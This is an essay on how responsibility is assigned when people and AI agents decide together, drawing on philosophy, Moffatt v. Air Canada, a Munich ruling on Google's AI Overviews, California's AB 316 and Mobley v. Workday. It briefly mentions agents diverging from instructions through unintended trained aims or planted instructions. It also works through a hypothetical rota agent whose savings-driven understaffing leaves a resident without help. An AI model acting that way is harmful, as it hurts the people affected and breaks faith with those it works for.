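# Who is responsible for decisions that people and AI agents make together

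## What responsibility means and what it requires

When people and AI systems make a decision together and it does harm, someone usually has to answer for it. Moral philosophy and the law both offer ways to work out who, but these were developed around people who act alone or inside organisations. They are hard to apply to an AI agent, a software system that carries out tasks with some independence from its users. An AI agent may do most of the work behind a decision, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, last revised 2023) reports that most philosophers agree present-day computers are not moral agents of the kind that can deserve blame. This difficulty arises in any human-agent team, meaning one or more people and one or more AI systems whose contributions together produce a decision or an action.

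### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose a town council uses an AI agent to read invoices, match each one to a supplier and recommend payment, and a clerk approves or rejects each recommendation. The agent matches a roofer's $48,000 invoice to another firm with almost the same name, and the clerk approves the payment. The firm that receives the money is insolvent and cannot return it, and the roofer has to borrow to pay her staff. An inquiry finds that a technician had switched off the check that compares account numbers because it slowed the system down, and had told nobody. "Responsible" can mean five different things here, and they do not all apply to the same party.

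Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not any blame is due. The agent has it, and so do the clerk and the technician. Few people dispute that an AI system can be a cause in this sense, but that leaves most questions about responsibility open. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter of a Cambridge handbook on AI, describes a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused their deaths but is not to blame for them.

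Role responsibility is a duty, fixed in advance, to see that something goes well. The council's finance manager has this duty for payments. She had it even when nothing went wrong, and having it does not mean that she failed in it. She had set up the account check herself, and the reports she read did not show that it was off.

People are answerable for what happened when others can rightly ask them to explain and justify it. The roofer can ask this of the clerk, who approved the payment. The clerk could give a good reply: the agent had marked the two names as a match, and the account check, which the clerk had every reason to think was running, had not flagged a problem. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a survey article about criminal law, illustrates this kind of reply with a driver who hits a parked car and owes its owner an explanation. If she swerved to avoid a child, or the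 steering failed although she had looked after the car, she escapes blame, but by explaining this she accepts that she was answerable. If she has no such explanation, the presumption that she is to blame stands.

Philosophers disagree about what people are answerable for. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), considers a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Other theorists hold that the driver has nothing to answer for, because the accident reflects nothing in his judgement. Kiener holds that the driver must answer for the death, because he caused a kind of harm he had a duty to guard against. The parents can demand an account from him, and shrugging the death off as bad luck would wrong them again. Kiener also distinguishes answering from reporting. An eyewitness can report what happened, while a person who answers gives the reasons that seemed good at the time.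 A log of an AI agent's steps would be a report in this sense.

To be blameworthy for an outcome is to deserve blame for it. In the council's case, the technician is blameworthy, having known what the check was for. This means that anger or punishment would be fair, but not necessarily that either should follow.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without blameworthiness. The council still owes the roofer $48,000, however carefully its members chose their staff and software. Under strict liability, a claimant or prosecutor need not prove carelessness or intent. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a British drugs law of 1964, under which a person carrying a listed drug was guilty even if he reasonably took it for baking powder. The usual defence of such laws is that proving what people knew is slow and expensive, and that a law deters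 nobody if the guilty can easily escape conviction. The article questions whether this justifies convicting the innocent, and favours the law's 1971 replacement, which let the accused go free if he could prove that he had no reason to suspect the truth. Conviction again depended on fault, but the burden of proof was on the accused. A similar rule might suit harm caused through AI, since the developer (the organisation that builds the system) and the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) usually hold the records that would show whether anyone was careless.

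The computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, worries that liability lets everyone else escape responsibility once a court has found someone to pay. What she calls accountability extends to everyone connected with the outcome, and she thinks it gives them all a motive to build safer systems.

### The conditions for blame

Most of the dispute over AI concerns blameworthiness, because its conditions are the strictest. Three conditions recur in the literature under varying names. The party must be a moral agent, able to weigh reasons and decide based on them. It must also have been able to influence what happened (the control condition) and have known what might happen, or be at fault for not knowing (the knowledge condition). *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh,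 2019) traces the control and knowledge conditions to Aristotle. A guest who breaks a vase in a friend's hall fails the control condition if a running child knocked him into it, and the knowledge condition if he hit it by opening a door and had no reason to suspect that someone had just put it there.

People disagree about when someone must have control to be responsible for an outcome. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. Most people would hold her responsible even though she had no control over the car at that moment, because she knew the risk when she set off. The chapter concludes that responsibility does not require control over a course of events once it has begun. But the driver did control whether to drive, so the example is arguably consistent with requiring control, if control over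 earlier choices counts. Either way, a commander or car owner who chooses to use an autonomous system cannot escape blame merely because nobody could control it afterwards.

Ignorance excuses people only when they are not to blame for it. A driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule is still to blame, because drivers have a duty to know it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies the same standard to executives. They are still to blame if they did not foresee which crew would skip which safety procedure, as long as they should have known that strong pressure to finish quickly makes such lapses likely.

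Many writers think that AI disturbs all three conditions. The team member that did most of the work may not be a moral agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that neither the developer, nor the deployer, nor the user (the individual who works with the system or supervises it) fully controls what an AI agent does. The agent may depart from the user's instructions because its training gave it aims that nobody intended, because a third party has planted instructions in something it reads, or because it makes things up. Coeckelbergh adds that an automated missile defence or trading program can act before anyone has time to step in.

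The knowledge condition is harder to meet when an AI system is opaque, meaning that its users, and often its makers, cannot tell why it produced a given output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions judges in several US states who relied on software to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending without fully understanding how it calculated the scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

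Trust in a machine can also override knowledge that people already have. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the plane as civilian. Their captains did not object, because they assumed that the cruiser's automated Aegis defence system was giving its crew information that they themselves lacked.

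### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Blame was hard to assign long before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In its purest form, a large organisation causes serious harm even though no member did much wrong. The standard example is the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, which killed nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight.

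Thompson argues that in such cases investigators can usually find more individual fault than organisations like to admit. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because every member could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. But he concedes that the harm may still be larger than all the individual shares of blame combined. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel and colleagues, defines the problem more strictly, as one that exists when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any individual in it.

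A group can reach that position without anyone being careless. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, retells an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a committee of three will cut pay to finance safety measures only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. In the simplest version, each member votes no on a different question and so opposes the cut overall. Every question still passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead, and each member can point to their no vote as evidence that they opposed it.

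A responsibility gap is a case in which blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for learning machines whose actions nobody controls well enough to take responsibility for them. For Da Silva, a gap exists when we can assign less responsibility under theories of blame than we strongly intuit is due, so there can be a gap even where some people deserve some blame. If a storm flattens a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to take the blame. Johannes Himmelreich, whose account Da Silva finds plausible, explains the difference by adding two requirements for a gap. Something at least minimally like an agent must have acted, and it must be true that a human who did the same would have been responsible.

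The council's mistake would be a responsibility gap if every check had been running and the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, but the agent had still paid the wrong firm, for reasons nobody could reconstruct and in a way nobody had cause to expect. A human clerk who mixed up the two firms so carelessly would deserve blame. Here the roofer would have the same loss, but no inquiry would find anyone to blame for it. If instead the manager had skipped a review, the developer had shipped a poor default setting and the clerk had glanced at the screen for two seconds, the case would be one of many hands. Each would deserve a small share of the blame, and a patient inquiry could establish more about how much.

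The line between many hands and a responsibility gap is less firm than these examples suggest. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the Zeebrugge ferry as a plain case of many hands, since several people were to blame. Pettit, writing about the same ferry, finds a deficit, because the courts penalised nobody as severely as seemed fitting. The two accounts differ over whether there is a gap whenever the total blame falls short, or only when nobody is to blame at all. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, denies that AI has produced a new problem, and argues that its supposed gap reduces either to many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. Many people do contribute to an AI system, including those who supplied data, wrote parts of the software years earlier or maintain a sensor. There is a true gap only if some blame is left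 over after an investigator has considered them all.

### Three answers

Coeckelbergh explicitly assumes, rather than argues, that only humans can be responsible. In his view, an AI system can act but lacks freedom and awareness, so responsibility for what it does stays with the people who develop and use it. He points out that this leaves open which of those people are responsible. Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is an abundance of responsible people. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, he counts software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among those who played a part.

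On a rival view, AI systems, or groups that include them, can be responsible too. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, think it reasonable to assign some blameworthiness to any agent with some autonomy, though they see no meaning in punishing a machine for retribution. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are more cautious. They compare artificial agents with dogs, and argue that people can correct or delete an artificial agent without supposing that it is morally responsible. Peter-Paul Verbeek locates moral agency in the combination of person and technology, which would make the human-agent team the thing to assess. Whether any present system qualifies depends on the conditions one sets, which range from having beliefs about its own beliefs to being able to suffer.

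The remaining answer is that sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias defends this view for learning machines in general and Robert Sparrow defends it for autonomous weapons, both because the people involved lack control. If only humans can be responsible, then nobody is responsible whenever no human meets the conditions. Not everyone who accepts such gaps in responsibility objects to them. John Danaher, whom Da Silva discusses, suggests that when every option will hurt somebody, it can be better to let a machine choose, even if nobody is to blame.

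### Whom it is useful to hold responsible

Whether a party deserves blame and whether it is useful to hold it responsible are separate questions. According to Da Silva, Pettit distinguishes blame from final accountability, which falls on whoever "carries the can", and from sanctions that aim to change future conduct. The council's finance manager might resign over the loss of the roofer's money without deserving any blame for it. Thompson makes a similar point about organisations. A court can fine a company without settling whether it is a moral agent, and the fine may compensate victims and deter others just as well either way. He would also have organisations appoint overseers with enough knowledge and independence to find and correct structural defects, so that if another failure occurs, there is someone whose job was to prevent it.

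*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. If an agent's owner dies while the agent keeps running, or hides behind anonymous shell companies, the state and third parties would benefit from some way to hold the agent itself to account. That may be good policy, but it is no reason to think the agent deserves blame. Da Silva has a related doubt about using legal liability to close a responsibility gap. The burden falls on someone who, by assumption, is not morally responsible, and the moral gap remains.

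All this assumes that the facts about who deserves blame come first and that practices of blaming should follow them. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace the opposite view to a 1962 essay by Peter Strawson, who held that reactions such as resentment make people responsible, provided the reactions are fitting. They sorted recent writers on AI by which of the two views each assumes, and found none who shared Strawson's view and also believed in responsibility gaps.

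## Air Canada's chatbot and the defence that the AI acted alone

A company can try to avoid liability for an AI system's mistake by arguing that the system acted on its own. The best-known test of this argument is a small claim against Air Canada over two tickets.

### A refund for a funeral flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims made after travel.

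Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, for about 1,640 Canadian dollars in all, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Emails went back and forth until February 2023, when a representative of the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still would not pay the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that the airline made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

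Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase is his paraphrase, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. The airline's actual argument was, if anything, weaker, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff do at work. If a call-centre worker had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline could not have escaped liability by blaming the worker.

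Rivers called the submission remarkable. He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt $812.02: $650.88 in damages, based on the difference between the full and reduced fares, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

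The decision carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal heard nothing about how the chatbot worked. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not say what reasonable care would have involved. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still argue that it had been careful and was not at fault for the mistake.

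### Google's summaries and the user who could have checked

A German court has since dealt more fully with the argument that people can check what an AI system tells them. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The results included an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from the pages it finds. It opened by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and tied the publisher to unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the page cited first did not mention the publisher.

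The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used, and referred the companies to an online form. A search eight days later still produced much the same text. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

German courts usually treat a search engine as only indirectly involved in any harm caused by the pages it lists. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the search engine becomes liable once someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. The Munich court, however, held Google directly liable for its AI summary because the summary was Google's own statement. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court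 also found that a narrower rule would leave victims without a remedy. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, since they had never made the false claims, and under the narrower rule Google would have had to act only on obviously unlawful claims.

Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that users might well know this, but held that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not generally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, because many people read only the front page. An AI Overview likewise reads as a complete answer, and those in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

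The argument is also weaker here than in Moffatt's case, where the person who could have checked was also the one who lost money. In Munich the users could have checked, but the publisher suffered the harm and had no way to make them follow the links.

The order is an interim injunction, so it awards no damages, and Google has said it will appeal (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Vetrugno thinks courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm are converging on the Munich court's view, and the Hamm case may take the question to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the court declined to treat AI summaries as the search engine's own commercial statements, because users understand them as summaries of other people's pages. The rulings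 do not directly conflict, since the Berlin case concerned trade marks and unfair competition. But the Berlin court's reasoning fits badly with a summary like the one in the Munich case, whose most damaging claims appeared on none of the pages it summarised.

### What California's law rules out

California has a statute against the kind of argument that Rivers rejected. Assembly Bill 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

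Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with any degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a hiring tool or a self-driving car.

Under clause (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The clause covers developers, deployers and users, as well as companies that adapt someone else's system.

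Under clause (c), the defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, meaning one that could defeat the claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. The defendant may also present evidence about causation, foreseeability or comparative fault, which is someone else's share of the fault.

An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), had no clause (c). Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read that version as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence on causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. Clause (c) names exactly these matters. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that the bill would bar, and one of the bill's supporters conceded that it did not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.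 Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, a statement from her office. The bill's effect depends largely on how courts interpret clause (c).

Suppose a property company in Sacramento uses an AI agent to sort repair requests. A tenant writes that her carbon monoxide alarm keeps sounding and that she has a headache. The agent files this as a flat battery and books a visit for the following week. Two days later the tenant is in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning, and she sues the company for negligence.

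The company cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent, not the company, caused the injury by misfiling the message. It can argue that a faster visit would have changed nothing, for example because a gas engineer who came the next morning for another reason tested the boiler and found it safe. It can argue that it had no reason to expect the mistake, because it had first tested the agent on 2,000 old messages and the agent had passed every alarm report to a person. It can also argue that the developer was partly at fault for changing the model overnight without telling its customers. The tenant still has to prove that the company was careless.

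The argument about foreseeability could bring the barred defence back in another form. A company that may not plead that its agent acted autonomously may still plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and this will sound more plausible the more opaque and independent the agent is. Much will depend on whether courts ask if the company could have foreseen the specific error or only that the agent would make some errors. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would misread a particular message, but anyone who uses such systems should know that they will misread some. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis that found the Overviews were correct 91 percent of the time, so Google can expect errors even if it cannot say which answers will contain them.

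Thompson holds executives to this kind of standard when they pressure crews and somebody skips a safety check. If courts adopt it for AI, the property company would have to show that it had planned for misfiled alarms, perhaps by sending every message that mentions carbon monoxide to a person. If courts instead ask whether the company could have foreseen the particular error, a tenant harmed by a well-tested agent may receive no compensation.

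### How a software vendor became an agent

Air Canada and Google offered their AI systems to the public themselves. Many companies instead buy software from a vendor, and a claimant may want to sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment platform of the software vendor Workday and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

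American laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was neither, since it only sold software. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent.

Agency is a legal relationship in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal. A lawyer who signs a contract for a client is an agent in this sense. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), agency requires that the principal agrees to the arrangement, the agent agrees or simply does the work, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, and the principal has control.

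Judge Rita Lin reasoned that, on Mobley's account, employers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding which applicants to reject. Workday's tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. Selling software to an employer is not enough to make a vendor an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over forty, for example, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

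Lin was also concerned about a gap in the law. At the hearing she asked about a vendor that sells employers a tool it knows screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers do not know this. The employers would lack the intent required for a claim of intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday, Inc., a company that can sign contracts and pay damages, not the software that "agent" refers to in computing. Lin did write that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating to "an automated agent versus a live human one", but she meant that a company cannot avoid its duties by using software to do the work. Workday has the duty not to discriminate. Mobley could not have sued its software, which has no duties to anyone.

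In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If companies were liable for the mistakes of human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for those of AI, they would have another reason to replace those people with AI. Under his proposal, the deployer would pay, not the software. The comparison with human agents is imperfect, because someone harmed by a human agent can often sue the agent as well.

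Control is the hardest part of agency to establish in Mobley's case, because employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, even if the principal never uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. These powers may well be enough to establish agency, but not to blame an employer, who can hardly overrule a rejection without knowing that something is wrong with it. Chang's argument also has to fit with the reasoning of Lin, who allowed the claim against Workday partly because Workday's customers did not seem to control it tightly, so suing them would not have been an adequate substitute.

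No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In 2024 the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. His remaining claims, that the tools reject some groups disproportionately, do not require proof of intent. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the country, in a case covering about 1.1 billion applications. In June 2026 she held that, under California law, Workday would be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers were also liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

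### Who pays and who deserves blame

These decisions all concern whether a company must pay, and none accepts the AI's independence as an excuse. But they do not settle whether an AI system could be blameworthy, because the judges did not need to decide that. Rivers called the chatbot part of a website without hearing any evidence about how it worked. California's law applies however sophisticated the system is, so even if a future AI met every condition for blame, its deployer could not use that as a defence. A deployer's liability is not evidence that its AI is blameless, just as an airline may have to compensate a customer for a call-centre worker's lie even though the worker deserves the blame.

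The Munich court came closest to the question when it weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation. According to The Decoder, it gave Google's side less weight partly because an algorithm had produced the opinion in the summary, which expressed nobody's conviction. The court held Google liable for a claim that, by the court's own reasoning, no person had come to believe. This makes sense as a rule about who must withdraw a false statement, but it would be an odd reason to blame anyone for lying.

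In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee gives a practical reason to focus on companies, quoting a warning that legal personhood for AI could let the businesses that profit from AI avoid liability. That reason for making companies pay applies whether or not an AI system can deserve blame.

The rulings also contain little about the people inside the companies. Rivers found Air Canada careless without identifying anyone who had been careless. The airline gave him no information about the chatbot, and he could decide the claim without it. Nissenbaum's worry that liability lets everyone else avoid responsibility applies even to this small case, because Moffatt won $812.02 without anyone having to explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

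## Treating AI systems like corporations

Courts and tribunals, including the one that ruled against Air Canada, treat companies as able to owe and neglect duties, although companies are not human. Some philosophers conclude that responsibility does not require being human, and that an AI system might one day be responsible in much the same way as a company. Christian List, a philosopher in Munich who has long worked with Philip Pettit on the responsibility of groups, has made this case in the most detail.

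### List's argument

The argument starts from the claim that some groups are agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on the two together. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. List thinks that firms, courts and states also fit this definition, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without attributing goals to them. Economists model a firm as pursuing profit, and Cold War theorists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. A crowd of pedestrians fails this test because attributing goals to the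 crowd does not help explain its behaviour.

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that some of these groups are fit to be held responsible, and they set three conditions. The party must face a morally significant choice, one in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and the control to choose between them. List's 2021 paper words the conditions slightly differently, as moral agency, knowledge and control, which are close to the usual conditions for blame.

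A well-organised company can meet all three. It has procedures for deciding what is permissible and for acting on the decision, often through a compliance department or an ethics committee. Outsiders can raise moral objections to what it does and get reasons in reply, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* bases its whole defence of corporate responsibility on this idea, and argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable, as any conversable agent is.

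List then points out that none of these conditions depends on what an agent is made of. Humans meet them with brains and companies with people and procedures, so in principle a machine could meet them with electronics. He even suggests that a company is already an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips. Any AI system that met the conditions would therefore be fit to be held responsible. Whether a given system meets them is a question of fact, and in 2021 he thought existing systems fell well short.

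The argument does not rely on the need to fill responsibility gaps, since a party must itself meet the conditions for responsibility. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, warns that the harm a gap causes does not prove that anyone can fill it. If an unforeseeable surge of pedestrians causes a stampede in a town centre and nobody did anything wrong, the crowd does not become responsible just because people were hurt.

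A critic might object that a company's actions are really those of its members, and an AI system's actions those of the people who built and run it. For companies, List can point to cases like Pettit's safety committee, which cuts pay although every member opposes the cut. He admits he has no such proof for AI, but thinks he needs none, because people cause an AI system to exist without being parts of it. He compares its designers to the parents of an adult, who shaped their child but are not normally responsible for what the child does now. In his view, people share responsibility for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it.

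Comparing developers to parents understates how much control developers have. Developers can test a system on ten thousand practice cases before releasing it and update it afterwards, which parents cannot do with a child. This is a good reason to give developers a larger share of responsibility than parents have, but it does not show that the system itself cannot have any.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. List notes that they also reject the responsibility of groups, so their position is consistent. List's argument can only persuade people who already believe that a company can deserve blame, and not merely owe money. But many people do believe this. Anyone who blames BP itself, and not just its managers, for the Deepwater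 Horizon oil spill is blaming something that people designed, and so needs some other reason to excuse AI.

### A present-day agent and the three conditions

Suppose a company that runs care homes uses an AI agent, built on a large language model, to write its staff rotas, and has told it to spend less on temporary staff. For one night, the agent schedules a single carer for 38 residents. A resident falls at one in the morning while the carer is busy on another floor, and she gets no help until five.

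The choice was morally significant, since leaving 38 frail people with one carer could be wrong whoever decides it. It is less clear whether the agent made a choice. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela would probably say that it did. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* (2025) reports that he examined two agents powered by language models and found that both had goals, made genuine choices and controlled their actions. One plays Minecraft and the other is a fictional killer drone, so this is more a thought experiment than a survey of working systems. Martela's standard, which comes from List and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is also easy to meet. Roughly, a system meets it if we need to describe the system as choosing in order to make sense of what it does. The rota agent probably qualifies, because tracing billions of calculations would tell the company very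 little, while knowing that the agent had a savings target and picked the cheapest rota that broke no rule helps explain what it did.

The second condition is harder to assess. List requires an agent to make moral judgements and respond to them. If a manager asks the agent whether one carer is enough for 38 frail residents, it will very likely answer that this is unsafe and give sensible reasons, which few systems could have done when List wrote his paper. But nothing in the example suggests that any such judgement affected the rota. Language models also sometimes answer the same moral question differently when the wording changes, which makes it doubtful that their answers reflect a settled judgement.

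Chatbots seem conversable in Pettit's sense, and they readily discuss their mistakes, but the discussion also has to change what they do. A care company that accepted that the March rota was wrong could rewrite its staffing rules, whereas the agent might agree with every criticism and still produce the same rota in April unless somebody had stored the conversation where the agent would read it. The agent also needs the facts. If nobody connected it to the care plans, it could not have known how many residents needed help at night, and it would fail the condition for that reason alone.

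The agent had control in the limited sense that its permissions allowed it to book a second carer. A stricter test is whether its assessment of the residents' needs affected what it did. The company could check by changing the records and running the agent again. If the agent adds a second carer to the rota when the number of frail residents goes up, its assessment of the residents is at least part of what drives its decisions. If the rota changes when someone only sorts the staff list by surname, the agent has much less control in this sense. One such experiment would not settle the matter, and a conclusive one may be hard to design for an opaque system.

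On this evidence, the agent plausibly meets the first condition and partly meets the other two. That is more than List expected of the systems he knew, but not enough for us to blame it as we would a human manager who wrote the same rota.

Many people would say that the agent fails for the simpler reason that it has no real moral understanding. On this view, it can write about a woman lying on a cold floor but does not grasp why that matters. List responds by separating responsibility from experience. In his view, being fit to be held responsible requires certain abilities, such as judging options and acting on that judgement, while consciousness matters to whether something has rights for its own sake. People blame a company when its negligence kills someone, even though the company feels nothing.

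List acknowledges a weakness in this answer. A company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can, and an AI system has no members. He replies that it does not matter how an agent comes to respond to reasons as long as it does, and that an AI system might do so in some other way. That may be true of future systems, but the example of companies supports his conclusion less than it seemed to, since every company we know of has people in it.

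### Companies with AI members

If companies do borrow moral understanding from their members, a group of people and AI systems might borrow it from the people. David Storrs-Fox, a philosopher at Oxford, develops this idea in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*. The paper begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many officials and doctors made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame may be small. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state as a whole is fully culpable.

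He then imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents do much of the work of engineers, quality inspectors and managers. He compares AI agents to dogs. An owner may be annoyed when a dog dirties the carpet, but most people do not think the dog is guilty, because it does not understand right and wrong. Today's Boeing has that understanding through its employees, who can recognise that the company was wrong to cut corners and can hire more experienced inspectors. The future Boeing would keep it as long as some human employees remained.

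But Storrs-Fox does not think this is enough to make the group culpable for everything it does. A group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that action, which requires people to have played the right sort of part in producing it. In the care company, for example, a regional director may know that one carer cannot look after 38 people. If the agent sends its rotas straight to the carers' phones and the director sees only monthly totals, the director's knowledge cannot affect the rota. Suppose instead that the software held back the rota for any night with fewer than two carers until it had been reviewed by a manager who had the time to think and the money to hire someone. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company could then be culpable for the rota as a whole, even if the manager who approved it was new, tired and only slightly to blame.

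An awkward consequence is that a company could escape blame for its worst decisions by keeping people away from them. It would still be to blame for arranging things this way if it had people who could see the danger when it did so, just as the driver with epilepsy is to blame for setting off. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators and managers should make sure people are in the right places, but he does not specify which places, so it is hard to tell how many real companies would meet this standard. He also thinks that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of such groups, so that something can always be held responsible for what they do.

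Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to leave the AI out and blame the human members as a group, because they may not form a group agent. The left-handed employees of a company do not form one, because they have no goals or decisions of their own apart from the company's. If AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees, the left-handed ones would be no better organised than before. This argument is convincing where the people are scattered through the organisation and software coordinates them. It is less convincing where a human board sets the goals and AI agents carry them out, since the board meets, votes and can be blamed as a board.

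### Partners or instruments

If we call an AI agent a member of a group, we assume that it acts together with people and is more than equipment they use. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, defends a similar view of self-driving cars and military robots. He accepts that these machines are fairly sophisticated agents, but denies that they act on their own. People start them, supervise them and can stop them, so he thinks we should see the people and the machine as collaborating.

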